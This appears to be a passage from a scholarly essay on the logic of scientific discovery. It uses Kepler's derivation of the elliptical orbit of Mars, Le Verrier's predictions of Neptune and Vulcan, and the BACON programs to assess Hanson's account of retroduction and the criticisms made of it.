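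Kepler's reason for suggesting the oval was the mechanism of the two motions, but the oval failed a test. That failure, together with the circle's, gave him a reason for suggesting a curve about halfway between the circle and the oval.

### The secant and the ellipse

Kepler still wanted to know *why* the orbit should come in by 429 parts in 100,000. In chapter 56, which Holder translates, he recalls worrying that his triumph over Mars had been futile. Then, "perhaps by chance", he came across the secant of 5°18′, saw that it was 1.00429, and felt as if he had woken from a dream. (Holder's translation prints the shift Kepler was looking for as 419 or 432, but half of 858 is 429.)

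The angle of 5°18′ is the largest that Mars ever makes between its lines to the Sun and to the centre of the orbit. When Mars is at the side of the old circle, its distance to the centre is 1, the centre is *e* from the Sun, and the lines between the three form a right-angled triangle. The secant of the angle at Mars is the length of the triangle's longest side, which is the distance from Mars to the Sun. By Pythagoras's theorem, this distance is √(1 + 0.0926²), or about 1.0043. It exceeds the radius by almost exactly the amount that Kepler needed to remove, so he could remove it by making the distance there equal to the radius.

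Kepler then generalised this to the whole orbit. Let β be the angle at the centre between the aphelion and a point on the circle. The distance from the Sun to that point is √(1 + 2*e* cos β + *e*²). Kepler replaced this with a simpler distance, *r*:

*r* = 1 + *e* cos β

The two formulas agree at the aphelion and perihelion, and elsewhere the new formula gives a smaller distance. The new distance falls from 1.0926 at the aphelion to 1 at the side and 0.9074 at the perihelion. If the orbit's radius is 152,350 in the earlier units, the aphelion and perihelion distances are about 166,458 and 138,242, compared with the 166,510 and 138,173 that Kepler found by triangulation.

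According to this formula, Mars moves towards the Sun and away again in a smooth oscillation, which Kepler called a libration. In chapter 57 he suggested that magnetism might cause it. If the planet were a magnet whose axis kept a fixed direction, the Sun would attract one of its poles and repel the other, drawing the planet in on one half of the orbit and pushing it out on the other.

The formula gives the distance of Mars but does not say in which direction to measure it. Kepler first placed Mars on the line from the centre to the point on the circle. This produced a lopsided curve that he called "puff-cheeked", and its directions disagreed with the vicarious hypothesis. He then placed Mars on the perpendicular from the point on the circle to the line of apsides. Measured from the centre, Mars is then cos β along that line, and *e* + cos β from the Sun in the same direction. Pythagoras's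 theorem gives its height above the line, *y*:

*y*² = (1 + *e* cos β)² − (*e* + cos β)² = (1 − *e*²) sin² β

The height of the point on the circle is sin β, so every height has shrunk by the same factor, √(1 − *e*²). The curve is therefore an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. For *e* = 0.0926 the factor is 0.9957, which gives an inward shift of 0.0043, or about *e*²/2. The halfway argument had produced the same ellipse. Kepler concluded that the ellipse and the librations "stand or fall together" (reprinted in Bosworth 1986, *The Revolutionary General*).

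A comparison with 28 of Tycho's observations, made around seven oppositions between 1583 and 1595, gave an average error of less than 3′ and none as large as 6′. The tables in use at the time were sometimes wrong by four or five degrees. Most of that improvement came before the ellipse, since measuring from the true Sun and correcting the Earth's orbit had already reduced the errors to a few arcminutes, according to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*.

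### How well the steps fit Hanson's types

Kepler plainly had reasons for choosing which curve to try before he tested it. But his search did not narrow steadily, as Hanson's list of types (non-circular, then oval, then ellipse) suggests it did. Kepler used "oval" in two senses. In chapter 44 it meant any closed curve that comes in at the sides, including the ellipse. After that it meant his egg-shaped curve, no variety of which is an ellipse. To reach the ellipse, he had to abandon the egg and look elsewhere among the curves that come in at the sides.

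Kepler's reasons for suggesting the ellipse also depended on the area rule. Without it, he could not have used the errors at the octants as a guide to the width of the orbit. He had adopted the rule because it was easier to calculate with and stayed close to another rule that he believed on physical grounds. At the time he had no independent evidence for the area rule, and the ellipse later became a large part of the evidence for it. The lecture notes defend him by calling the area rule a working hypothesis, and argue that the reasons for adopting a working hypothesis differ from the reasons for accepting conclusions drawn with its help. This is close to Hanson's distinction, but it applies to a tool used in the inquiry, while Hanson considered only the hypothesis under investigation.

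Symmetry, one of the considerations on Hanson's list, does appear in Kepler's account. On a circular orbit, the planet's movement towards the Sun was slightly smaller just after the aphelion than over an equal arc just before the perihelion. The new distances made the two movements equal. Holder points out that Kepler linked his conviction that he had found the truth to this unexpected symmetry. Kepler was therefore offering the symmetry as a reason to accept a hypothesis he already had, whereas Hanson's argument requires it to be a reason for suggesting one.

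### Did Kepler only describe the facts?

Mill held that Kepler had merely described where Mars had been, so he would have thought that most of this discussion missed the point. According to Lugg (1989), in *History, Discovery and Induction*, the inferences Mill was willing to credit to Kepler were that Mars would keep moving round the same ellipse and that it had passed through the points between its observed positions. Mill thought that an observer with good enough eyes, in a suitable position, could simply have seen the ellipse.

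This is hard to believe because the orbit of Mars is so nearly circular. In a drawing with a radius of 10 centimetres, the ellipse falls less than half a millimetre inside the circle at the widest gap. Kepler also had no such drawing to look at. To turn Tycho's observations into positions in space, he needed a theory of the Earth's orbit, the vicarious hypothesis, and the assumption that Mars returns to the same place every 687 days. Kepler therefore reached some of what Mill called description through a long argument.

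Mill could reply that these inferences only made up for Kepler's poor viewing position, and that their result was still a description. Whewell agreed that the ellipse truly described the path but denied that this made it any less an induction. He compared the observations to loose pearls and thought Kepler had to supply the string, the concept of an ellipse, from his own mind. Finding the right concept was the difficult part, and once Kepler had it, any competent astronomer could have drawn the inferences Mill mentioned.

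Mill and Whewell were partly arguing over the word "induction". Mill allowed that Kepler's guesses were "skilful" and not merely lucky, which leaves room for good and bad reasons for guessing. For Hanson's purposes, Whewell's historical account is more useful than his image of the string. Whewell counted nineteen hypotheses about Mars but treated them as one connected investigation in which Kepler learned from each failure what to change. He also thought that Kepler's many errors were typical but that recording them was unusual, since most people quickly forget the suppositions they have rejected.

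Hanson wrote that Whewell's account of Kepler was "little better than the modern hypothetico-deductive account". Lugg argues convincingly that this is unfair, because Whewell spent much of his history explaining why Kepler replaced one supposition with another, and Hanson was looking for reasons of just this kind.

Peirce came to regard Kepler's work as a model of retroduction, but he had once thought poorly of it. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) he wrote that Kepler had blundered from one irrational hypothesis to another, and had tried twenty-two before hitting on an orbit that a modern logician would have tried almost at once. Peirce later withdrew the remark as foolish and admitted that he had made it without studying Kepler's book. He brought much the same charge against Mill. Oddly Influenced's *Peirce on Kepler* prints the harsh verdict directly after the admiring one.

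The harsh verdict is wrong about the start of Kepler's work. His predecessors measured from the mean sun and misplaced the centre of the Earth's orbit, which could produce errors of more than four degrees. A logician who tried an ellipse at that stage could not have noticed an improvement of eight arcminutes. But Peirce had a point about the later stages. By the time Kepler was working on the egg-shaped orbit, he had the area rule, knew that the orbit lay inside the circle, and was already using an ellipse as an aid to calculation. If he had treated its width as adjustable, he could have found the answer much sooner. He was held back by his demand for a physical cause, which had earlier led him to measure from the true Sun.

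### Reasons without a separate logic

The Canadian philosopher Andrew Lugg agreed with Hanson that Kepler's discovery was reasonable, but thought that this made Hanson's philosophy of discovery unnecessary. In "The Process of Discovery" (1985), as Bosworth reports it, Lugg found a rationality in Kepler's research that gained nothing from "philosophical articulation". He thought that Hanson had described the research well enough but distorted it when he tried to show its rationale. Lugg wrote that historians' circumstantial inquiries give us "all that we need to understand scientific research".

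In *What Generativism Is Not*, Lugg (1992) restated the position in reply to a critic, Brian Baigrie. Lugg wrote that one need not believe in a "logic of discovery" to regard Kepler as having reasoned logically to his conclusion. Baigrie had accepted that Kepler always had good reasons for changing his views, but objected that these reasons could not guarantee an ellipse and that Newton, not Kepler, established the orbit. Lugg answered that Newton did not establish it either if "establish" means to demonstrate conclusively, and that both men did if it means to argue well from what one has reason to believe.

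Lugg makes a strong case against the idea of a separate logic. An inward shift of 0.0043 was worth trying because two calculations had missed by equal amounts in opposite directions, given the area rule and the accuracy of Tycho's observations. An astronomer who understood this would learn nothing more by fitting it into Hanson's schema. Lugg also notes that Peirce and Hanson both describe a long process and then try to reduce it to a single retroduction. Kepler met several surprises, including the wrong distances, the errors at the octants and the coincidence of the secant, and each gave him a reason for suggesting something different.

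The distinction between the two sorts of reason survives this criticism better than the schema does. A historian explaining Kepler's choices still has to say whether a given consideration made a curve worth trying or showed that it was right. The mechanism of the two motions gave Kepler a reason to try the oval but could not show that the oval was right. The vicarious hypothesis is a stranger case, because Kepler had shown that it was false and had no reason to believe in its circle, yet he went on using it for directions, which he had good reason to rely on.

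Lugg's view of justification is harder to reconcile with Hanson's account. He held that we can explain a scientific theory's authority by reviewing how scientists "generated" it, a term he used for both its discovery and its later consolidation. On this view, the argument that led Kepler to the ellipse also helped justify his accepting it. The halfway argument does seem both to have given Kepler a reason for trying the curve and to give anyone who accepts the area rule some reason to think it correct.

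Lugg also points out that Kepler had the ellipse before he had convinced himself that it made good physical sense. So although physical reasons guided Kepler to the Sun, the speed rule and the egg, he proposed the ellipse on the basis of a number and a formula, and looked for a physical cause afterwards.

### The story Kepler printed

All these writers relied on Kepler's own account of his work, which is not a reliable history. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, calls it a "didactic or rhetorical pseudohistory" and credits much of the research that showed this to William Donahue, who translated the *Astronomia nova* into English. Voelkel adds that Kepler never claimed it was a true record.

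The book departs most from the actual course of Kepler's research in where it introduces physics. Kepler had pursued a physical approach from the start of his work with Tycho, but in the book he first tries the vicarious hypothesis, the most general theory of the traditional kind, and turns to physical causes only when it fails. He discovered the correction to the Earth's orbit, which appears in part 3, before he had finished the research that appears in part 2.

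Voelkel argues that Kepler rearranged the story because he expected opposition. Tycho had objected "vehemently" to mixing physics with planetary theory. After Tycho died, his son-in-law won the right to censor any of Kepler's work that used Tycho's observations, and Tycho's former chief assistant urged Kepler to give up the whole approach. Kepler therefore wrote a narrative in which the traditional methods fail first and his own appear to be the only remedy.

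Donahue found a more specific problem in 1988. Kepler's Discovery quotes Donahue's conclusion that Kepler "could not possibly have used the triangulation to determine the orbit", because the method was too imprecise and had served only as a guide to his theorising. Kepler calculated a table of positions from the ellipse and then tried to pass them off as results of triangulation. Calculating positions from a theory to compare them with observations is legitimate. But if the supposedly measured distances came from the ellipse, their agreement with it is no evidence for it, and they cannot have been Kepler's reason for proposing it.

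These findings weaken Peirce's argument more than Hanson's later one. Peirce's claim that Kepler had a sound motive for every change is about what happened, and a narrative that Kepler arranged to persuade hostile readers is poor evidence for it. Anyone making the claim now has to consult the letters and manuscripts, as Voelkel did.

Once Hanson had given up describing how hypotheses come to mind, the order of events mattered less to his case. The errors at the octants were a reason for trying a curve halfway between the circle and the auxiliary ellipse, and anyone can check the arithmetic. It also doesn't matter whether Kepler came across the secant by chance, because the match between 1.00429 and the 429 parts he needed would have been just as good a reason if he had been looking for it or a friend had pointed it out.

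The corrected history supports Hanson's account in one respect. Kepler had physical reasons for preferring theories centred on the Sun before the tests failed, and these guided his choice of what to test, though his book makes his physics look like a remedy for the failures. His reasons therefore fit Hanson's description of reasons for suggesting a type of hypothesis better in the corrected history than in the book.

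But the book also makes the reasons look more compelling than they were. Kepler wanted his readers to believe that only physical reasoning could lead to the orbit of Mars. His friend David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer, kept sending him alternative theories built in the traditional way from uniform circular motions. The third of these reproduced an ellipse that seemed indistinguishable from Kepler's own. Kepler attacked it viciously and broke off the correspondence. A philosopher who reads *Astronomia nova* as a record of the inquiry will wrongly conclude that Kepler had exhausted the traditional type of hypothesis before he abandoned it.

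## What makes a type of hypothesis plausible before testing

Many of Kepler's reasons for choosing a curve were specific to his problem, such as the size of an error at the octants, but Hanson thought that some reasons for suggesting a hypothesis recur throughout science. His list, which Nyrup traces to Hanson's 1958 and 1965 papers, includes analogy, symmetry, simplicity and elegance. Hanson did little to explain how any of them works. In his introduction to Hanson's essays, Lund remarks that these reasons all seem too far from deductive logic to earn philosophers' respect.

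### Analogy

An astronomer who tries a non-circular orbit for Jupiter because Mars has one is arguing by analogy. She needs a case she understands, some resemblances between the cases, and a feature to carry over. Her argument supports only a type of hypothesis, in this case that the orbit is non-circular. She would be wrong to carry over the exact shape, because the eccentricity of Mars's orbit is 0.093, while Jupiter's is 0.048 and Venus's is 0.007.

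Observations of Jupiter alone could hardly have suggested in Kepler's time that its orbit is elliptical. An ellipse with Jupiter's eccentricity is only about 0.12% narrower than a circle drawn around it. At the octants, this difference changes the planet's direction from the Sun by about two arcminutes, roughly the uncertainty in Tycho's observations.

A resemblance between two things is a reason to expect them to share a feature only if it is relevant to that feature. Mars and Jupiter are both named after Roman gods, but this is no reason to expect their orbits to be similar. Kepler had a better reason, because he believed that a single power in the Sun moved all the planets. If that power produced a non-circular orbit for Mars, it might well do so for Jupiter. The analogy is therefore only as strong as the belief about causes behind it. Kepler was wrong about how the Sun moves the planets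 but right that it acts on all of them in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that analogies are widely recognised to aid discovery, though philosophers still dispute how to characterise analogical arguments. Hanson knew that analogies can also mislead. One of his examples was the zoologist Niko Tinbergen's comparison of instinct to a lavatory cistern, which empties all at once when someone pulls the chain. The comparison helped make sense of why instinctive behaviour is all-or-nothing. Tinbergen then looked for counterparts in instinct to a cistern's leaks and blockages, and only some of these ideas proved helpful.

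Hanson thought that a model must differ from its subject to be useful. A replica of a Spitfire that was exact in every part would be another Spitfire, just as hard to understand as the first. Every useful analogy therefore has features that do not carry over, and a scientist cannot always tell in advance which ones.

Reichenbach saw a similar weakness in the analogies Erwin Schrödinger used in developing quantum mechanics. According to Nyrup, Reichenbach considered them an excellent guide to discovery but objected that they relied on assumptions that hold only for a single particle. A physicist can picture the wave for one particle as spreading through ordinary space, but the wave for two particles needs a six-dimensional space.

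### Symmetry, simplicity and elegance

A symmetry argument says that if a situation is the same throughout in some respect, the hypothesis should be too. For example, if all directions from the Sun are alike, the Sun's pull at a given distance should be equally strong in every direction. This is a reason for suggesting laws in which the force depends only on distance.

Similar reasoning can mistakenly favour circular orbits, because a circle is the only closed curve that looks the same in every direction from its centre. Someone who reasons this way expects the orbit to share the symmetry of the force law, but it need not, because a planet's path depends on its speed and direction at some moment as well as on the force.

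A symmetry may also hold for some laws and fail for others. Until the mid-1950s, physicists generally assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right. This assumption had worked well for gravity and electromagnetism, but in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that it failed for the weak nuclear force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay.

Arguments from simplicity usually compare hypotheses by counting something, such as the adjustable quantities whose values have to come from measurement. They can give a scientist a reason to test the simpler hypothesis first even if it is no more likely to be true, because a hypothesis with one adjustable quantity often takes fewer observations to refute than a hypothesis with five.

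Bode's rule shows how simplicity can fail as a guide. The rule adds 4 to each number in the series 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. On a scale that puts the Earth 10 units from the Sun, the results are close to the distances of the planets known in the 1770s, when the German astronomer Johann Bode popularised the rule. Uranus, discovered in 1781, was at 192, close to the rule's 196. The rule also gave 28, where there was no planet, and from 1801 astronomers found asteroids at about that distance. But as Hanson points out, it gives 388 for Neptune, which is at 301. The rule was simple and had done well on new cases, but nobody knew of any reason it should be true.

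Elegance is the hardest of the four to define. Hanson spoke of its role in designing research programmes, which suggests that it matters more for choosing a line of research than for choosing which hypothesis to try. Presumably the scientist judges that a few ideas fit together well and explain a great deal.

Hanson gave a good example of how elegance can mislead, although he was making a different point. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler and Daniel Bernoulli developed an elegant mathematical theory of fluids. Much of its elegance came from assuming an ideal fluid, with no viscosity or resistance, which left out what made real fluids difficult. No such fluid exists. Hanson exaggerated when he claimed that ship designers and engineers could not use a line of the theory, but they did have to build a separate discipline, hydraulics, from observations and practical recipes.

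### Is the inverse-square argument a deduction?

Hanson's best case is Newton's reason for expecting an inverse-square law of gravitation, which does not depend mainly on any of these four considerations. Hanson combined Huygens's formula with Kepler's third law. He left out the constants, but including them makes it easier to see how much the argument proves. Kepler's law becomes *T*² = *kr*³, where *k* is the same for every planet, and the force on each unit of mass is (4π²/*k*) × 1/*r*². A single number, 4π²/*k*, therefore gives the strength of the Sun's pull on all the planets. The argument also excludes rival laws. If the force fell off with the cube of the distance, *T*² would be proportional to *r*⁴, and Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would take 27 years to complete an orbit instead of just under 12.

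Given Huygens's formula, Kepler's third law and the inverse-square law imply each other for circular orbits, so the inference from Kepler's law to the inverse square is a deduction. It also fits Hanson's schema for retroduction, because Kepler's law is a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if the force followed an inverse-square law. But the deduction also rules out the inverse cube and every other power, whereas the schema requires only that the inverse square would explain the fact.

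The argument is a reason for accepting the modest hypothesis that the Sun's pull on the known planets falls off in this way, provided their orbits are close enough to circles. It is only a reason for suggesting Newton's full law of 1687, because Newton had to extend the result to ellipses, moons and bodies falling on the Earth to reach that law. Considerations such as analogy and simplicity are most useful when a scientist goes beyond what the deduction proves.

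### The planet that was there

In a 1962 essay, Hanson described how the French astronomer Le Verrier twice proposed unseen matter to explain a planet's irregular motion. Le Verrier was right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury.

Astronomers recorded Uranus 19 times between 1690 and 1771 without realising that it was a planet. When Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, he could not fit these old observations and the modern ones to a single orbit. He abandoned the old ones, leaving open whether they were inaccurate or something unknown was acting on the planet. Uranus soon began to depart from the new tables too.

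Another possibility was that gravity does not quite follow the inverse-square law. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was still mentioning this in 1846. Le Verrier refused to doubt the law and pointed to its history. In the eighteenth century, Newton's theory had seemed to account for only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Alexis Clairaut suggested adding a term to the law, but the error turned out to be in his own calculations. The law had survived other apparent failures too.

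Le Verrier argued that the unseen planet must be massive and lie beyond Uranus. It probably moved close to the plane of the Earth's orbit, since Uranus hardly strayed north or south of its expected path. He took the planet's distance from Bode's rule, which put it about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Astronomers knew how to calculate the disturbance that a known planet causes, but he had to work backwards from the disturbance to the planet's mass and orbit, a problem with eight unknowns.

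On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier presented his final results to the French Academy of Sciences. He claimed that his predicted position for the planet was accurate to within 10° and expected its disc to be about 3″ across. On 23 September Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for it. That night Galle and his assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, found an object that was not on their star chart. It was less than 1° from the predicted position and just under 3″ across, and by the next night it had moved.

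The English mathematician John Couch Adams had independently worked out an orbit for Neptune, also using Bode's rule. His orbit and Le Verrier's were both wrong, but in the mid-1840s they happened to run close to the planet's real path. At most other times the predicted positions would have been much less accurate. Le Verrier was therefore right about the type of hypothesis, even though one of his reasons for it was bad.

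### The planet that was not

Mercury's perihelion slowly moves round the Sun. Le Verrier began working on Mercury before he took up Uranus, but had failed to make theory and observation agree. By 1859 he had analysed 14 transits, in which Mercury crosses the face of the Sun, and about 400 other observations from Paris. The pull of the other planets should have moved the perihelion by 527″ a century, but it had to move 38″ more to match the observations.

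Le Verrier did not believe that errors of observation could explain the difference. Skilled astronomers would have had to mistime the transits by several minutes, and their mistakes would have had to change steadily over 92 years.

Le Verrier also considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than astronomers supposed. This would produce the extra motion, but it would also conflict with the theory of the Earth's motion. Some people had suggested a planet that always stayed hidden behind the Sun. It would have to orbit in exactly a year, which Kepler's third law rules out so close to the Sun. The French mathematician Joseph Liouville had also shown in 1842 that this arrangement would be unstable. Le Verrier could therefore reject this form of the hidden-planet hypothesis without using a telescope.

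His success with Neptune encouraged Le Verrier to consider unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. He calculated that a planet closer to the Sun would need a larger mass to have the same effect on Mercury's orbit. At 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would have to be as massive as Mercury and would never appear more than about 10° from the Sun.

Le Verrier saw that this case was weaker. A faint planet beyond Uranus could easily have escaped notice, but a bright one near the Sun should have been seen during total eclipses or as a black dot crossing the Sun's disc. So he suggested a swarm of small bodies instead.

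A village doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a round black spot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, and presented the observation to the Academy in January 1860. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier calculated from Lescarbault's figures that it orbited the Sun in less than 20 days and had about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, which was far too little to explain the 38″. Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer in Brazil, had been studying the same part of the Sun at the same time with a better telescope and had seen nothing.

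Reports of planets inside Mercury's orbit continued for decades, but no one confirmed any of them. The discovery of Neptune had given astronomers a good reason to look for a planet near the Sun, but not to trust a doubtful sighting. Hanson attributed most of the reports to "wishful seeing" or fabrication.

By the 1890s, some astronomers were prepared to change the law of gravity. The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off with a power of the distance slightly greater than 2. Simon Newcomb, another American astronomer, thought this much simpler than some of the alternatives. On Hall's hypothesis, a planet's perihelion advances by half the excess over 2, multiplied by the planet's average motion. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, or 538 million arcseconds, so an exponent of 2.00000016 gives an advance of 43″ a century, close to the improved measurements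 of the time. But the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140″ a century, which Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion ruled out in the early twentieth century.

Albert Einstein accounted for Mercury's excess in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. In each revolution, the orbit turns by this fraction of a full circle:

12π²*a*² / [*c*²*T*²(1 − *e*²)]

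Here *a* is half the longest diameter of the orbit, *T* is the period, *e* is the eccentricity and *c* is the speed of light. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million kilometres, *T* is 88 days and *e* is 0.206, so the fraction is about 0.00000008. Over 415 revolutions this adds up to 43″. Hanson gave the observed excess as 42.56″ ± 0.94″. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, whereas astronomers already knew every quantity in Einstein's formula.

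### Track records

According to Nyrup, Hanson thought analogy or simplicity should count in favour of a hypothesis because experience shows such considerations to be fairly reliable, and the American philosopher Wesley Salmon, who responded to him in 1967, gave much the same reason. Salmon treated these considerations as bearing on a hypothesis's prior probability, its probability before the test. *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991) also presents plausibility as the most natural reading of prior probabilities.

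This answer relies on induction by enumeration, which Peirce illustrated with coffee beans. Hanson had criticised it as an account of where new hypotheses come from, but he could use it without contradicting himself to judge how well a way of choosing hypotheses has worked.

A track record also explains why finding Neptune strengthened the case for Vulcan. Le Verrier's record could be described as one success at inferring a planet from the disturbances it caused, or as part of a longer record, going back about a century, of Newton's law surviving several apparent failures. Both descriptions favoured looking for unseen matter near Mercury. A record of bright objects that astronomers had overlooked near the Sun would have been much less encouraging. Hanson gave no rule for choosing the right description, and we cannot derive one from the record itself.

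If people usually forget the hypotheses they have rejected, as Whewell thought, analogy and simplicity will seem more reliable than they are. A fair count of successes and failures would have to include ideas that people dropped before publishing anything.

Even with an accurate record, Le Verrier could not have known whether Mercury was another case like Uranus. Hanson compared Le Verrier's swarm of small bodies with the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930. In one kind of radioactive decay, electrons come out with different energies, which seemed to conflict with the conservation of energy. Pauli supposed that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy. At first the neutrino explained nothing else, just as the small bodies explained only the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Physicists detected the neutrino in 1956.

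Proposing something unseen to preserve an accepted law succeeded with Neptune and the neutrino but failed with Vulcan. These three famous cases are too few, and too obviously selected, to give a useful success rate. But Le Verrier did not need a high rate to justify searching for Vulcan. A planet near the Sun would have solved a serious problem, and astronomers could look for one by watching the Sun with telescopes they already had.

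## The objection that the schema neither produces nor supports a hypothesis

Critics of retroduction raise two objections to Hanson's schema, which runs from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. They argue that the schema cannot produce a hypothesis, and that explaining a fact gives no reason to believe the hypothesis. For example, when Le Verrier worked out that a planet near the Sun would explain Mercury's extra motion, he had already thought of the planet, and the fact that it would explain the motion did not make the planet real.

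### The hypothesis is already in the premises

Peirce claimed that abduction is "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In 1958 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that Peirce's schema introduces no new idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, the second premise is that if A were true, the surprising fact would be a matter of course. Nobody can write that premise without having already thought of A. Hanson's schema for a single hypothesis has H in the same place, so the objection applies to it too. Someone who knew only the schema and the death rates in the two Vienna divisions could not have derived the hypothesis that matter from corpses was the cause.

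Frankfurt considered a more charitable reading, on which abduction selects the hypotheses worth testing from those people already have. He rejected this too, because Peirce admitted that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same facts, and a criterion that all of them meet is not much use. Igor Douven, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that Frankfurt took "accounting for" a fact to mean only entailing it. Few philosophers now think that entailment is enough for explanation, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would explain the facts satisfactorily. The reply works only if we can tell which explanations are satisfactory, and Hanson's rule against explaining green gas by green atoms was a small step toward doing so.

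Laudan (1981), in *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, made the same complaint about Hanson directly, writing that he approved of a logic of discovery but advocated a method for evaluating hypotheses, not for discovering them. Laudan found it just as odd that Reichenbach, who was notorious for excluding discovery from philosophy, favoured a rule that does produce hypotheses. Under Reichenbach's "straight rule", an observer expects the proportion found so far to continue. Applied to Peirce's sample of coffee beans, the rule gives a figure for the whole cargo that nobody needs to have thought of beforehand. The rule is limited to hypotheses about proportions, while Hanson's schema can take any kind of hypothesis, but someone has to supply it first.

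Peirce did not separate producing a hypothesis from judging it. Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, quotes a 1901 passage in which abduction covers "the invention, selection, and entertainment of the hypothesis". Peirce explained the invention by people's natural knack for guessing right, and argued that human history had been too short for them to reach their scientific theories by chance. Such a knack may explain where good guesses come from, but it does not make guessing a form of reasoning in Peirce's sense, which requires conscious control. A summary of Tomis Kapitan's work in The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, makes the distinction that Frankfurt's objection suggests. On this account, selecting a hypothesis is an inference about what to do, while generating one "is not inferential at all".

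Paavola still defends abduction as a weak form of inference that is useful in discovery, provided we consider how people use it over the course of an inquiry as well as whether it is valid. This view fits Kepler's work, in which each failure changed what he tried next. But it shifts attention from the schema to the inquiry, as Lugg had wanted.

### Where a type comes from

Hanson's later schema gives him a better answer to Frankfurt. Its second premise mentions only a hypothesis of H's *type*, so someone can use the schema before anybody has formulated H. But because the premises mention the type, somebody must already have thought of it.

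Sometimes a scientist can work out the type of hypothesis needed. Kepler could infer from the errors of a circular orbit that the true orbit came in at the sides, and Newton could derive the inverse-square type from two formulas. In these cases a calculation produces the type, and the schema only records it.

More often, scientists take the type from a stock of familiar ones. Bouvard had already hinted at an unseen body that disturbs a planet, so Le Verrier did not have to invent the idea. Frankfurt's objection is weaker here than against the schema for single hypotheses, because types can be reused and a science has fairly few of them. It is just as strong, though, when the type is new. In 1859 astronomers could consider unseen planets, swarms of small bodies and changes to the law of gravity, but nobody had a theory like general relativity to put in the premise.

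In 1982 the philosopher Robert McLaughlin defended reasoning in discovery without relying on the schema. Nyrup reports that McLaughlin separated the invention of hypotheses from their appraisal and then argued that the same considerations serve for both. An *enhancement argument* supports an existing hypothesis, for example by pointing out that it resembles a successful one. An *advancement argument* uses the same resemblance to construct the hypothesis, which therefore has an argument in its favour from the start.

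Le Verrier's use of Bode's rule illustrates McLaughlin's point. He used the rule to find a distance for the planet beyond Uranus, but he could also have cited it to support a distance he had guessed. The rule would have been an equally poor reason for both purposes, so critics can fault him for relying on it either way.

McLaughlin's argument undermines the old view that philosophers can assess only finished hypotheses. If they can say whether an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible, they can also say whether it was sensible to look for hypotheses by following the analogy. The argument does not show that scientists usually find hypotheses this way, or that any method of finding them is reliable. Laudan doubted that any method could reliably generate likely hypotheses.

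### Discovery as a search

Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought discovery was much like solving a puzzle. The solver searches through possible states for one that meets a goal, using rules of thumb to decide what to try next. If he was right, people can produce new hypotheses by following rules, without any special faculty of insight.

Between 1978 and 1990, Simon, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed a series of programs called BACON to put this into practice. The first version, BACON.1, rediscovered Kepler's third law from the distances (*D*) and periods (*P*) of three planets by looking for a combination of the two that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, the program divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them.

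| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance *D* and period *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. The ratio *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the ratio by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. This product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet. The program reaches Kepler's law this way without anyone having entered the formula.

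The programmers had supplied nearly everything else, however. They chose the two quantities that matter. The planets are imaginary, and Langley and his colleagues admitted that they had contrived the figures to fit the law exactly. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, adds that the same three planets also fit a quite different formula:

*P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10

A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would decide between them, since its period would be 64 by Kepler's law and 69 by this formula. BACON.1 never generated the rival formula because its rules build only products and ratios. So the program searched within a type of hypothesis that came from the people who wrote its rules.

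A later version, BACON.3, used more realistic figures. Its distances were close to Kepler's, but instead of periods it was given a "slope" for each planet, which is the planet's average speed around the Sun in degrees a day (0.986 for the Earth). Heeffer correctly objects that no table of these slopes appears in *Harmonices mundi* (1619), the book in which Kepler published the law. The objection is weak by itself, because anyone who knows a planet's period can find the slope by dividing 360 by the number of days.

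Heeffer's criticism is far more damaging in the case of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one substance to another. BACON also "rediscovered" the law that the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction have a constant ratio, but its programmers had given it the sines. For centuries the main authority had been a table by Ptolemy. For light entering water from air at 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, it gives refracted angles of 8°, 15.5°, 22.5° and 29°. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the last, up to 80°. Someone had evidently adjusted the measurements to fit an arithmetical pattern. A program searching these figures for a formula could have fitted them perfectly with a quadratic and missed the sine law.

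Kepler was more skeptical of a very similar table by Witelo, a thirteenth-century writer on optics. While working from it in 1604, he noticed the regular steps and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his observations.

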